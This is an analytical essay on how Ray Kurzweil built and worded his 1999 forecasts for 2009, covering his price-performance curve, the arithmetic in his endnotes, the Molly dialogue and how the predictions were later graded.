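# How Ray Kurzweil built and worded his 1999 predictions for 2009

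## What the 2009 chapter is and how it is laid out

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast how computers would develop over the twenty-first century and how people would live alongside them. In chapter nine, titled "2009", he describes that year in the present tense, as if reporting from inside it. The chapter runs to thirteen printed pages and covers subjects from computer memory to warfare. After 2009, several people, including Kurzweil, graded the chapter's predictions. Their results differed widely, in good part because of how he had built and worded the chapter.

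Kurzweil was an engineer before he was a forecaster. In 1976 his company brought out the Kurzweil Reading Machine, which scanned print in any typeface and read it aloud so that blind people could use ordinary books. According to Lemelson-MIT's *Raymond Kurzweil*, a profile from the prize programme that honoured him in 2001, he went on to found companies for music synthesizers and speech recognition. His first book with forecasts, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, came out in 1990. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, a long review of his own record, Kurzweil (2010) explained that he had started collecting data on technology to time his inventions, because he thought most inventions fail by coming too early or too late.

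The fields Kurzweil worked in appear throughout chapter nine: reading machines for the blind, dictation software, and electronic instruments that behave like a piano or a violin. He also reports that "interactive brain-generated music" is a popular genre in 2009. Two chapters earlier, he mentions that he is a director of Neurosonics, the small Baltimore company behind that technology.

Viking published the book in 1999, but Kurzweil wrote the forecasts a little earlier. In the chapter he says he wrote the book in 1998; in his 2010 review he says "mid to late 1990s". One of the chapter's endnotes cites a newspaper article from May 1998, and another gives late 1999 as the expected launch date of Bluetooth, the short-range radio link. He was therefore forecasting about eleven years ahead.

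### Where the chapter stands in the book

Part One of the book, "Probing the Past", is about evolution and intelligence. Part Two, "Preparing the Present", covers building artificial brains and bodies and ends with a chapter called "1999". Chapter nine opens Part Three, "To Face the Future", and chapters on 2019, 2029 and 2099 follow it.

In a note at the front, Kurzweil tells readers that they may decide "the future can't wait" and go straight from the prologue to Part Three. Readers who do this miss the chapters in which he argues for the law of accelerating returns, his claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially because each advance helps to make the next. He does not repeat the argument in chapter nine, so these readers get the forecasts with very little of the reasoning.

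The chapter begins with two epigraphs: the artist Ben Shahn recalling his wish to live at a time "when something big was going on", and a computer-industry pun, "shift happens". Kurzweil then cites a common saying, that people overestimate what can happen in the short term and underestimate what will happen in the long term. He writes that because the pace of change keeps rising, even one decade can count as "a long-term view". This makes predicting too little the error to worry about, although the saying by itself would caution a ten-year forecaster against predicting too much. He makes this argument in a single sentence, which is the only remark on method in the main text.

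After that comes "It is now 2009", followed by ten topics, each under its own heading. The first and longest, on the computer itself, covers the size of machines, memory, wireless links, dictation, displays, chips, and the figures for computing power. Under education, children learn to read with software that speaks the text aloud. Under disabilities, deaf people carry machines that transcribe what others are saying, and "walking machines" let some paraplegic people climb stairs. Communication covers translating telephones, encryption and sex at a distance, and business and economics ranges from the stock market to roads that steer cars. Politics and society is mostly about privacy, a growing movement against technology and an underclass without the skills for work. In the arts, painters and musicians work with software partners. The three short paragraphs on warfare include flying weapons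 as small as birds. Under health and medicine, doctors examine patients remotely and consult expert systems. The last topic, philosophy, has two paragraphs on machine consciousness and the Turing test, in which a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which.

Five of the chapter's six endnotes belong to the first topic, and the sixth belongs to a dialogue at the end. The other nine topics have none. In the notes, Kurzweil writes from the standpoint of 1998 and gives prices, companies and expected launch dates. A reader may well find his reasons for what he predicted about wireless cables, but is very unlikely to find them for his predictions about schools or war.

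Chapter ten, on 2019, reuses the same headings, which shows where some of the vaguer trends described for 2009 were supposed to lead and by when. Cables "are disappearing" in 2009 and "have largely disappeared" by 2019. Hard drives and other rotating memories are "on their way out" in 2009, and electronic devices have fully replaced them by 2019. Given the later chapter, "on their way out" means something like halfway, though alone it could describe almost any stage of a decline.

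### Forecasts in the form of reports

Elsewhere in the book, Kurzweil makes his predictions in the future tense. In the prologue he writes that in the next decade "we will see translating telephones". In chapter nine he switches to the present tense and claims that the device is widely used, not just that it exists, describing it as "commonly used for many language pairs".

In the prologue, Kurzweil also includes a margin of error when he calls the best computers of the day about a million times simpler than the human brain, "give or take one or two orders of magnitude" (a factor of ten or a hundred either way). In chapter nine he gives no probabilities, and he attributes the only range of dates to unnamed people in 2009, who are increasingly confident that a computer will pass the Turing test within "another one or two decades".

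Kurzweil writes the chapter as a report from 2009, so he invents some recent history for it. In his account, human typists took dictation "until a few years ago", and teachers worried about reading software in "the early '00 years", though children and parents took to it anyway. "Recent controversial studies" have found that pupils learn basic reading and mathematics as readily from software as from teachers, which most families had already believed for years. "A recent poll" has found that both men and women prefer female personalities for their software assistants. The favourites are Maggie, who describes herself as a Harvard Square waitress, and Michelle, a New Orleans stripper.

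Presumably nobody, including Kurzweil, took Maggie for a forecast. But she appears in the same paragraph and tense as a statement he certainly meant as a forecast, that at least half of all transactions take place online. Other sentences are harder to classify. In one, "a company west of the Mississippi and north of the Mason-Dixon line" has passed a trillion dollars in market value, a description that fits Microsoft, near Seattle. The sentence could be a joke, a stock tip or a forecast with an unusually exact threshold, and it may well be all three.

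The vignette, a scene written as if the future had already arrived, works well for a general reader. Someone who would never read a table of probabilities can picture a blind woman talking to a navigation device that is "kind of like a Seeing Eye dog that reads and talks". The vignette also covers what has not happened by 2009. Household robots are "not yet fully accepted", most classes still have a human teacher, and machines built atom by atom exist only as demonstrations. Readers can easily miss that these are forecasts too, and they keep the chapter from sounding promotional.

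The chapter's wording makes its predictions hard to grade. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* called scoring them "a difficult and contentious exercise". For example, Kurzweil writes, "People typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies." Unlike most sentences in the chapter, this one includes a number, but Kurzweil doesn't say whether he means Americans, office workers, or everybody. He also doesn't define a computer or name a survey that could settle the matter at the end of 2009. Because he states every claim as plain fact, readers can't tell which ones he was confident about and which he added for colour.

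Kurzweil argued in 2010 that he had specified his predictions "by decades (not years)", so a miss of a year or two should not count for much. The book's structure gives him some support, since Part Three moves from 2009 to 2019 to 2029. The wording does not support him, because "It is now 2009" names a specific year.

### Molly

Like others in the book, the chapter closes with a conversation between the author and a woman whose lines are in capitals. She introduces herself as "the reader" at the end of chapter one. Kurzweil doesn't name her until the start of chapter seven, where he calls her Molly and gives her a diary about diets and a dorm party, so people who skip ahead to Part Three won't know who she is. In chapter nine she is ten years older, works on advertising copy and has a fiancé called Ben, while the author is still in 1999. When she asks what technology lets them talk across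 the ten years, he answers "poetic license", which he calls a very old one.

Reviewers disliked the device. Publishers Weekly's trade review of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* called it "an awkward dialogue with a woman from the future". Rad Geek People's Daily's *Claim Chowder*, a blog post that reprinted the whole chapter on December 31, 2009, called it a "goofy technique". The device deserves more attention because Kurzweil uses it to ask Molly how his predictions have done, and she assesses them.

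Molly says the translating telephones work "not very well" and are "constantly screwing up", but she uses one anyway because Ben's father lives in Belgium and speaks no English. Her answer is consistent with "commonly used", but it implies lower quality than a reader would have expected from the main text, where Kurzweil does not mention translation errors. It is unclear whether a grader in 2009 should have looked for a telephone that translates well or one that people use despite its errors. When a commenter on the blog post complained about flawless universal translators, Rad Geek People's Daily replied that Kurzweil had predicted only something good enough for basic communication. That standard is close to Molly's description but does not appear in the ten topics.

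The chapter makes two claims about cancer, and Kurzweil endorses only the weaker one. Under health and medicine, he reports that bioengineered treatments "have reduced the toll" from it. Molly finds this understated and says the treatments "have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer". Kurzweil answers that this is "just not a prediction I was willing to make", because cancer research has raised so many false hopes and the evidence in 1998 was too thin. Yet he supports Molly's line with an endnote about Judah Folkman, a researcher at Children's Hospital in Boston, whose drugs stopped tumours in mice from growing blood vessels. He adds that drugs which work this well in mice often work in humans. Whatever he intended, he could have pointed to Molly's line if cancer deaths had collapsed by 2009, and when they did not, nobody could fairly hold him to it.

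Molly mentions some things that are not in the main text. She has "image transformers", software that changes a caller's face, clothes or surroundings on the screen without the caller knowing, and she has caught Ben using it to undress an old girlfriend. This prediction is as definite as any under the ten headings. In another exchange she objects that she sees no sign of the virtual partners the author called popular. The author suggests that "it might just be the circle you move in", a reply that could also have been given to a real grader who relied on personal experience.

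In 2010, Kurzweil divided the chapter into 147 predictions under its ten original headings, with no section for the dialogue. Leaving out the dialogue seems sensible, since a character who contradicts him cannot be speaking for him throughout. The dialogue is still evidence of how sure he was. In it he calls his predictions "fairly conservative", says they come from "technologies and trends I could touch and feel", and describes the cancer treatments as "kind of iffy". He never speaks so directly about his own confidence under the ten headings.

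### The same year in other words

Kurzweil also stated his forecasts for 2009 in two shorter forms, neither of which matches the chapter exactly. The contents page has a summary under each chapter title, and a time line at the back of the book includes both past and future years.

| Subject | Chapter nine | Shorter version |
|---|---|---|
| Buying and booking | Software assistants "routinely assist" with transactions; at least half of all transactions are online | Contents page: "most routine business transactions" are between a human and a virtual personality |
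| Translating telephones | "commonly used for many language pairs" | Contents page: "commonly used" |
| Economic growth | Continuous, "despite occasional corrections", thanks to the knowledge content of products and services | Time line: continued, thanks to accelerating returns from computer technology |
| Falling prices | Worried economists early in the decade, until they saw them as a good thing | Time line: "now occurring outside the computer field" |

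The first row has the largest gap. In the chapter, Kurzweil says that spoken-language interfaces handle simple business well and that designers "frequently" give them animated personalities. He never says that most routine business goes through such a personality. A plane ticket bought through a web form in 2009 would count towards his "at least half of all transactions" but against the claim on the contents page. The chapter on 2019 has a similar mismatch. On the contents page, a $1,000 device roughly equals the human brain in computing ability, but in the chapter the device costs $4,000. At the doubling rate Kurzweil gives in the prologue, once every twelve months, the two statements are two years apart.

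These differences affected the grading. Alex Knapp of *Forbes* went through the 2009 predictions and found most of them wrong. The New Atlantis's favourite item from his list, on growth and falling prices, uses the time line's wording. Kurzweil graded the chapter's sentences. He called his forecast of continuous expansion "clearly correct" in spite of the recession, and his first reason was the phrase "Despite occasional corrections", which the time line's sentence on growth doesn't include.

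## From the price-performance curve to the figures for 2009

In chapter nine, Kurzweil makes three predictions about computing power in 2009: a $1,000 personal computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second, supercomputers would match the human brain at 20 million billion calculations per second, and people would be linking idle machines on the internet into virtual supercomputers with a brain's capacity. He shows his calculations for the first two in endnotes, so readers can check them. Those calculations extend a curve he drew in chapter one, and he justified the extension with a theory about evolution.

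### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's theory starts from "order", which he defines as information that fits a purpose. Doubling the size of a phone book adds data but no order. For living things the purpose is survival, so a design has more order the better it helps them survive. Evolution keeps what works and builds on it. DNA, for example, gave later organisms a record of earlier designs. Order therefore grows exponentially, and the time between important events shrinks. Kurzweil says the first cells took billions of years, later milestones hundreds of millions, and those of primate evolution tens of millions.

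Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of evolution, with written designs in place of genes. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and built them by hand. By the 1990s they were using computers to work out many details of the next generation. He concludes that technology, including computing, must therefore speed up too.

Order has no unit of measurement, and someone has to judge which events count as important, so a forecaster can't use the argument to work out whether computers should double in power every year or every five years. Kurzweil's claim about computing is much narrower. It concerns price-performance, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, which anyone can plot from old specifications and price lists. The figures for 2009 all come from this measured trend, and the theory of evolution only gives a reason to expect the trend to continue. By 2010, Kurzweil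 was stating the law itself more narrowly, as a claim that basic measures of information technology follow predictable exponential paths. He said it didn't cover other products, such as men's razors.

Moore's law is the best-known trend in computing. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noted that the area of a transistor on a chip was halving every year, and in 1975 he changed the period to two years. Smaller transistors also switch faster. Kurzweil reasoned that every two years the same money buys twice as many transistors, running twice as fast. This fourfold gain is equivalent to doubling every twelve months, the rate he used in all his calculations for 2009. The rate holds only if chip designers can use the extra transistors at the same time, which he thought they were getting better at.

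He expected Moore's law to end by about 2020, when parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms thick. He thought price-performance would keep growing anyway, because Moore's law was only the fifth technology, or "paradigm", behind the growth. Mechanical calculators came first, followed by machines built from electromechanical relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each had arrived "just when needed", so he expected a sixth, probably chips with many layers of circuitry, and after that perhaps carbon nanotubes or computing with light. His forecast for 2009 did not depend on a new paradigm, because he expected Moore's law to hold well beyond that year. It assumed only eleven more years of doubling every twelve months.

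### Forty-nine machines

Kurzweil's chart in chapter one covers forty-nine computing machines from 1900 to 1998, and an endnote gives the data. For each machine, he converted the time needed for one addition into additions per second, which he calls calculations per second. He then adjusted the price to 1998 dollars and worked out how many calculations per second $1,000 would have bought. A Pentium II computer from 1998, for example, takes five billionths of a second per addition, so it performs 200 million calculations per second. It cost $1,500, which works out to 133 million per $1,000.

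He plotted the results on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by ten and steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. Through the points he fitted a fourth-order polynomial, a curve of the form

log P = a + bt + ct² + dt³ + et⁴

where P is price-performance and t is time. Such a curve can bend several times, so he had not forced the points into a straight line. He got something close to one anyway, with a slight upward bend. He gives the doubling time as three years from 1910 to 1950, two years from 1950 to 1966, and one year by the late 1990s. The bend suggested to him that the rate of growth might itself be growing exponentially. For his forecasts he assumed that it was not, and kept the doubling time at one year.

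The endnote's data support the long trend better than the one-year doubling time. From the first machine to the last, price-performance doubles about 44 times in 98 years, or once every 2.2 years on average. The doubling time is just under a year between the Pentium computers of 1993 and 1998, but it is sixteen months between the last two entries, from 1996 and 1998, and nineteen months between the IBM PC of 1982 and the 1998 entry. If Kurzweil had used nineteen months, his starting figure for a personal computer would have grown to about 18 billion by 2009 instead of 300 billion.

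Kurzweil calls the machines "notable" and gives no rule for choosing them. The oddest entry is the first, the Analytical Engine, which the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s and never finished. Kurzweil dates it to 1900, the year he estimates its technology became feasible, and gives it a price of $1 million. Including this questionable entry doesn't help his case, because without it growth in the early decades would be slower and the later acceleration more striking.

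A more serious problem is that the kind of machine on the list changes. In the 1960s and 1970s, the list mixes large and small computers, and the small ones often give far better value. For example, the Apple II of 1977 scores seven times as high as the Cray-1 supercomputer of the same year. From 1982 on, every entry is a personal computer, so some of the growth over the century comes from dropping expensive machines from the sample.

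### The sums in the endnotes

The brain capacity figure comes from chapter six. Kurzweil takes 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, which makes 100 trillion connections, and assumes that each can make 200 calculations per second, all at the same time:

10¹⁴ connections × 200 per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

He calls this "a conservatively high estimate" and says other estimates are lower by a factor of ten to a thousand. By the lowest of these estimates, the 32-teraflop machine that the company NEC was planning in 1998 would already have exceeded the brain. (A teraflop is a trillion floating-point arithmetic operations per second.) The figure of 200 per second is especially uncertain. In a comment on *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a LessWrong forum post about Kurzweil's chart, one reader argued that the effective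 rate is below 10 per second.

For the personal computer, Kurzweil starts from 150 million instructions per second for $1,000 in 1998. Eleven doublings multiply that by 2,048 and give about 300 billion in 2009. He then cuts the result to about 100 billion because, he says, instructions are "less powerful than calculations". This doesn't fit his chart, where a calculation is a single addition. In a note to chapter six, he calls the same 150 million "calculations" and doesn't reduce the figure.

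The trillion comes mostly from another kind of hardware. In 1997, $2,000 bought specialised chips for neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain, that could perform 2 billion connection calculations per second. That is 1 billion per $1,000, and twelve doublings raise it to about 4 trillion in 2009. Kurzweil expected computers by then to do both kinds of work. If "even 25 percent of the computations" were of the neural kind, he wrote, a trillion was a reasonable estimate. He seems to have added the two like this:

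0.25 × 4 trillion + 0.75 × 0.1 trillion ≈ 1.1 trillion

Neural chips supply more than nine-tenths of the total, but he gives no evidence for the 25 percent figure. His sum works if a quarter of the $1,000 is spent on neural chips, but he wrote that a quarter of the computations are neural. Ordinary processors would then have to perform the other three-quarters. They can manage at most 100 billion computations per second, so the total could not exceed about 133 billion.

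Kurzweil says the most powerful supercomputers are 20,000 times as fast as a $1,000 personal computer, and 20,000 times a trillion is 2 × 10¹⁶, the brain figure. In chapter six, however, he puts the ratio at one thousand to ten thousand, which would give between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶. He also says there that IBM was building a 10-teraflop machine. Doubling that speed every year for eleven years gives about 20,000 teraflops, which again matches the brain figure in 2009. But IBM hoped to reach 100 teraflops only around 2004, a pace that Kurzweil describes as "just what Moore's Law predicts". A tenfold gain in six years means doubling every 22 months, and at that pace the best machine of 2009 would have reached about 700 teraflops.

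In chapter six, Kurzweil writes of such projections, "Of course I may be off by a year or two." A year or two is a fair allowance for an error in a starting figure, since at his rate of growth a machine half as fast as he thought reaches any given level one year late. But the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with every year of the forecast, as the table shows.

| Starting point | 2009, doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
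|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer: 150 million instructions per second for $1,000 in 1998 | 307 billion | 24 billion | 7 billion |
| Neural chips: 1 billion connection calculations per second for $1,000 in 1997 | 4.1 trillion | 256 billion | 64 billion |
| Supercomputer: 10 teraflops in 1998 | 20,480 teraflops | 1,610 teraflops | 450 teraflops |

### The computers of 2009

In his 2010 review, Kurzweil graded the personal-computer forecast correct because of graphics cards, which do the same simple arithmetic on many parts of an image at once. Nvidia's GTX 280 peaked at 0.9 teraflops and cost about $500. A card from ATI reached 2 teraflops for about the same price. He estimated that the rest of the computer cost another $400 to $500, so a buyer could build a machine with roughly a teraflop for $1,000.

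Three entries later in the same review, he notes that most of the processing power of business computers still came from fast serial computation, "usually over two billion operations per second". A trillion is 500 times that. Main processors had two or four cores by then, which narrows the gap but leaves it large. Kurzweil had based his chart on the time a machine takes to add two numbers. By that measure, an ordinary computer of 2009 belongs in the last column of the table, well short of the 100 billion he had allowed for conventional processing.

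His laptop examples suggest that the shortfall came partly from component speeds rising too slowly. The typical late-1990s machine he cites ran at 150 megahertz, and a ThinkPad on sale when he wrote the review ran at 2.6 gigahertz, about seventeen times as fast. His twelve-month rate required the speed of each component to double every two years, or increase about 45-fold over eleven years. Graphics cards made up for slower growth in speed by doing far more calculations at once.

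Whether the forecast came true therefore depends on what counts as a calculation. A graphics card can do about a trillion arithmetic operations per second at its peak, while the main processor can do a few billion additions. Kurzweil's 2010 review of this forecast does not mention neural-connection calculations, which supplied nearly all of the trillion in his sum. In his defence, graphics cards are much like the hardware he had in mind, since both do simple, repetitive work in parallel. He was right that this kind of chip would reach a trillion long before ordinary processors did.

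Kurzweil also does well on another check. In the comments on *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a former chip designer used Wikipedia's figures to track computing per dollar. It rose a hundredfold from 1997 to 2003 and another hundredfold by 2012. Interpolating between those dates gives a gain of about 1,000 times from 1998 to 2009. Kurzweil had assumed 2,048 times, which is about twice the gain for the best-value hardware of any type, a difference of one doubling.

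Kurzweil did much worse on supercomputers. IBM's Roadrunner sustained just over 1 petaflop (1,000 teraflops), a twentieth of the 20 petaflops he had forecast. He graded this "essentially correct" because IBM was already building a 20-petaflop machine. A looser definition of a calculation doesn't narrow the gap, because both figures are in the same unit. A brain estimate ten times lower would narrow it, since Roadrunner would then have had about half a brain's capacity, but he had put the number 20 million billion in the forecast itself.

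The forecast about idle computers also fell short, although Kurzweil graded it correct. His leading example was Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their machines to simulate how proteins fold. It was running at 3.9 petaflops, which he calls "almost one quarter" of the brain's speed but is closer to a fifth. He also cites an analyst's estimate of 20 to 100 petaflops for Google's servers. That would be enough, but Google was using those servers for its own work, and the forecast was about harvesting unused capacity.

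### Objections to the curve and the law

Kurzweil doesn't directly address in the book whether he picked machines that fit his line. He does say that several observers noticed the same growth in the 1980s, among them the roboticist Hans Moravec. This is weaker support than it seems, since the endnote lists Moravec's data among the sources for the chart. *Trends in the cost of computing*, a review by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the progress of AI, covers later series compiled by other researchers, including one by the economist William Nordhaus from 2001 and another by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom from 2008. For the 1980s and 1990s, AI Impacts mentions a rate of a tenfold gain every four years, or a doubling about every fourteen months. The rapid growth was clearly not a product of Kurzweil's selection, but the exact rate is less certain. Over eleven years, doubling every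 twelve months gives a total gain of about 2,000 times, compared with about 560 times at the rate AI Impacts mentions.

Another common objection is that exponential growth runs into limits. Kurzweil raises it himself with the example of rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they meet a predator or run out of room. Growth of this kind follows an S-curve, rising steeply and then levelling off. In 1999 he replied that innovation removes the levelling-off, so computing could grow "essentially without limit". In 2010 he argued more carefully that each paradigm follows an S-curve, but that when one runs out, it creates "research pressure" to find the next. By then he accepted that physics sets limits, which he expected computing to reach late in this century.

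The later reply is better, but research pressure only gives people a reason to look for a successor, without guaranteeing that they will find one on time or that the new technology will improve at the old rate. Kurzweil's evidence is four successful transitions between paradigms that he identified in hindsight. A five-year gap between two paradigms would barely show on a chart of the whole century, but it would ruin a forecast for a particular year.

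Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, questioned whether Moore's law was a law. He thought it was a set of expectations and goals within the industry, because chip makers planned for the rate and then worked to meet it. Kurzweil replied that the growth began decades before there were any chips, and in 2010 he added that it had continued through the Depression and two world wars. This is a good answer to Isaac, because nobody in 1930 was trying to keep up with Moore's law. But it doesn't make the trend a law with a fixed rate. By Kurzweil's own account, the doubling time had changed from three years to two and then to one, and he had no rule for when it would change again.

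Kurzweil also became more confident about the shape of the curve. In 1999 he thought it might be bending upward, but in 2010 he called it "perfectly smooth" and "doubly exponential", meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The data in the book are not that smooth. Colossus, a British code-breaking machine from 1943, scores sixteen times as high as the Datamatic 1000 from 1958. Other sources also use the stronger description, including *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), an investor's blog post whose version of the chart runs to 2016.

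Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* fitted a double exponential by eye and got a doubling time of 0.93 years for 2023, while recent analyses had found two to three years. It argued that those analyses missed the longer trend because they covered only the graphics-chip paradigm. Extended to 2030, the double exponential gives a gain of about 1,000 times, and ordinary exponential growth gives about 10. Several readers objected to the fit. The former chip designer pointed out that a hundredfold gain had taken six years, the next nine, and the latest eleven. Those figures imply that growth has been slowing since 2003, which is hard to reconcile with a double exponential, where growth speeds up.

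The newest point in the post is a 2023 graphics card, AMD's RX 7600, which offers 21.4 teraflops for $270, or about 79 trillion calculations per second for $1,000. Between the Pentium II of 1998 and this card, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys doubled about every sixteen months. Kurzweil had expected $1,000 to buy the brain's 20 million billion calculations per second by around 2020, which is some 250 times as many as it buys at the AMD card's price.

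Measures of computing performance per dollar still depend on what one chooses to count. According to one of the commenters, Nvidia's RTX 4090 performs about 82 trillion general-purpose operations per second, or 661 trillion if one counts the less precise 8-bit arithmetic that AI systems can use. Our World in Data's chart *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), last updated in October 2025, uses theoretical peak speed at 32-bit precision, although AI training usually runs faster at lower precision. It includes only graphics chips that developers have used to train large AI models or that manufacturers designed for machine learning. It also counts only the chip's purchase price, whereas Kurzweil's prices for personal computers covered the whole machine.

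## From computing power to claims about daily life

Kurzweil took his figures for computing power in 2009 from the price-performance curve, but little else. Only three of the 147 predictions he later counted in the chapter are about how many calculations computers can perform. Some others depend loosely on the same trend. If chips keep getting smaller and cheaper, one could reasonably expect lighter portable computers and memory with no moving parts. But he did not derive these predictions by calculation, and he could not have calculated how children would learn to read or whether people would trust a household robot.

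For a prediction about daily life based on computing power to come true, five things must happen. Computers must become fast enough for a task, and somebody must write software that does it well. A company must turn the software into a product that people can afford. Many people must then start using it, and it must change how they work or live. The curve covers only computer speed. If each of the five had an 80 percent chance of happening by 2009, given that the earlier ones happened, the chance of all five would be about 33 percent. Kurzweil never sets out these steps or estimates how likely any of them is.

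### Dictation, from chip to habit

One of the chapter's boldest claims is that people create "the majority of text" with continuous speech recognition, software that takes dictation at normal speaking speed. In 1998, Kurzweil had good evidence that computers were fast enough for this. He had founded Kurzweil Applied Intelligence in 1982 to build a voice-operated word processor, a technology he calls "hungry for MIPS" (millions of instructions per second). Early versions had small vocabularies and required users to pause between words. While he was writing the book, personal computers became fast enough for continuous speech, and he credits Moore's law. He dictated much of the book with his former company's latest program, Voice Xpress Plus, at around a hundred words a minute.

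Continuous speech recognition software needed more than fast computers. According to *Developing Continuous Speech Recognition Technology that Uses Natural Language Processing Commands*, a US government report, the work was too risky in the early 1990s to attract private investors. In 1994 the government agreed to share the cost of a three-year project at Kurzweil's company, and the results later went into Voice Xpress. Kurzweil had misjudged the timing of such software before, even in the field he knew best. In the late 1980s he predicted that large-vocabulary continuous recognition for specific tasks would emerge in the early 1990s, but, as he acknowledges, it took until about 1996.

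By 1998 there was also a reasonably priced product. Speech Technology Magazine's *Bold Beginning for A New Speech Recognition System* listed Voice Xpress Plus at about $99, with a vocabulary of 60,000 words and dictation straight into Microsoft Word. The quality of such programs was less certain. In the book's prologue, Kurzweil compares their accuracy to that of a human typist. Miastkowski (1999) was more cautious in *Voice Xpress 4 Eases Training*, a report for PC World, writing that the four big makers updated their programs every few months and that each update brought "truly easy and useful" voice recognition "a bit closer".

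Kurzweil's largest jump is from dictation software being on sale to people dictating most of what they write, and he gives no argument for it. He offers no sales figures and no comparison with how quickly people took up earlier office machines. His own experience gives some reason for doubt. He admits that he did not get a hundred words written every minute because "I change my mind a lot", and faster input doesn't help much when thinking is the slow part. People also write in shared offices, classrooms and trains, where dictating would disturb others and let them overhear. An earlier product from his company had been popular with people who had difficulty using their hands, but most people did not have such a strong reason to stop typing.

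The social effect Kurzweil describes, the end of human transcriptionists, could happen even if his claim about the majority of text were wrong. It requires only that doctors and others who already dictated switch from a typist to a program.

Many other claims in the chapter depend on speech recognition, including those about pupils' tablets, animated shop assistants, devices for blind and deaf people, and translating telephones. If Kurzweil overestimated how well the software would work, or how much people would like talking to machines, he would be wrong about all of these at once, so they are not independent predictions.

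### What Kurzweil used instead of the curve

In chapter one, Kurzweil describes a life cycle of technology with seven stages. In the precursor stage, people can imagine a technology but nobody has built it, as with Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of aircraft. The second stage is invention and the third is development, which can matter more than invention; his example is Henry Ford's mass production of cars. At maturity, the technology is so much a part of life that many people expect it to last forever. Then a "pretender" arrives, and its supporters announce victory too early because it still lacks something important. A later newcomer supplies what was missing, and the old technology passes through obsolescence to antiquity, like the horse and buggy.

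He illustrates this with the phonograph record. The cassette tape was the pretender. It was small and could be re-recorded, but listeners could not jump straight to a song. The compact disc let them do so and sounded better, and records began to decline in the early 1990s. Kurzweil says the printed book was facing its own pretender. The screens of the late 1990s had poorer resolution and contrast than paper, and they flickered. In chapter nine he predicts that engineers will have fixed all of these faults, giving displays "all the display qualities of paper", and that people will routinely read books on them.

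The life cycle is a useful way to ask what a new product still lacks, but it doesn't help much in predicting dates. Kurzweil says obsolescence may take up 5 to 10 percent of a technology's life. For the phonograph, which Thomas Edison invented in 1877, that is roughly a decade. For the printed book, which is about 550 years old, it is between 30 and 60 years, too wide a range to show how far paper would have declined by 2009. Pretenders are also hard to recognise at the time. Cassettes outsold records in the United States for several years in the 1980s, and they looked like a false start only after the compact disc succeeded.

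The life cycle may also explain why Kurzweil describes hard drives as "on their way out", since the phrase fits the stage of obsolescence.

He relied even more on products from his own companies. One company sold the Kurzweil 3000, a program for people with reading disabilities that shows an image of the page and highlights the words as it reads them aloud. In chapter nine, children use software that displays "the full image of documents" and reads aloud "while highlighting what is being read". The product already existed, so the forecast was really about how many children would use it. One of his speech company's first goals had been a listening device for deaf people. Lernout & Hauspie, the Belgian firm that bought that company in 1997, was preparing to demonstrate a telephone that would translate between English and German. Kurzweil expected the telephone to go on sale early in the next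 decade.

Kurzweil based his predictions about other firms' technology on their announcements. Three of the chapter's six endnotes cite products in development. Two are about Bluetooth, and the third is about a display from the Seattle company Microvision that projects images onto the retina. Military pilots were already using the display, and the company's chief executive expected a consumer version before 2000. Kurzweil claimed only that such glasses "are also used" in 2009, which allowed for a delay of nine years. He left less room for delay in his prediction about roads that steer cars. In chapter eight he cites an American consortium that predicted them for the first decade of the century, and in chapter nine he describes them as in use.

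These are the "technologies and trends" he tells Molly he could touch and feel. Working with them gave him a good idea of what software could do, but his view of how eagerly people would use it came from inventors and early customers.

Kurzweil's best argument about adoption concerned disability. He writes that the computers of the time could do only narrow tasks, but a blind or deaf person often needs help with a narrow task and can supply the broader intelligence. Such a person also has a good reason to put up with mistakes. He also considers an obstacle to his "walking machines," which many paraplegic people could not use because their joints had stiffened after years of disuse.

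### Prosperity, Luddites and the underclass

Kurzweil's claims about society are the least directly tied to his curve of computing power, though he does derive continuous economic growth in chapter eight. He argues that most new wealth consists of knowledge, which, unlike materials, does not run out and grows exponentially under the law of accelerating returns. "The Law of Accelerating Returns includes financial returns," he writes, and he gives continuing economic growth as a key implication. As evidence, he cites congressional figures showing that the value of American shares more than tripled between 1989 and 1997, while the value of real estate and durable goods rose by a third.

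This argument depends on two meanings of "returns". In chapter one, returns are the valuable products of an evolutionary process, such as better designs. In chapter eight, they are also profits and share prices, which depend on what investors expect and can fall while the technology improves. Even if knowledge makes economies grow over a century, a recession can still happen in any given decade.

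He also explains why he expects a growing "neo-Luddite" movement, named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. He argues that automation removes jobs at the bottom of what he calls the skill ladder and creates better ones at the top, so workers have to keep gaining skills. He thinks this has been good for most people, and by his figures the share of American civilians with jobs rose from about a third in 1870 to about two-thirds in 1998. But new jobs elsewhere are little comfort to people who lose theirs. This is a plausible motive for a protest movement, but not a basis for predicting how large the movement would be in 2009.

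The chapter also says that the underclass left behind by the skill ladder "appears to be stable" in size. Kurzweil does not explain how he reached this conclusion, and his own reasoning suggests that the underclass should grow. If the skills needed for work "soar ever higher", more people should fall behind unless education or something else compensates. He says public assistance and general affluence keep the underclass politically quiet, but this does not explain why its size would stay the same.

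### How good the method was

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judged the parts of Kurzweil's method separately. They tested his broad law by asking whether its pattern would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. A few more meteor impacts could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years, and a second, worse Black Death could have stopped European technology before the Renaissance. Because the law's timing depended on such accidents, they called it "a literary device rather than a valid scientific theory".

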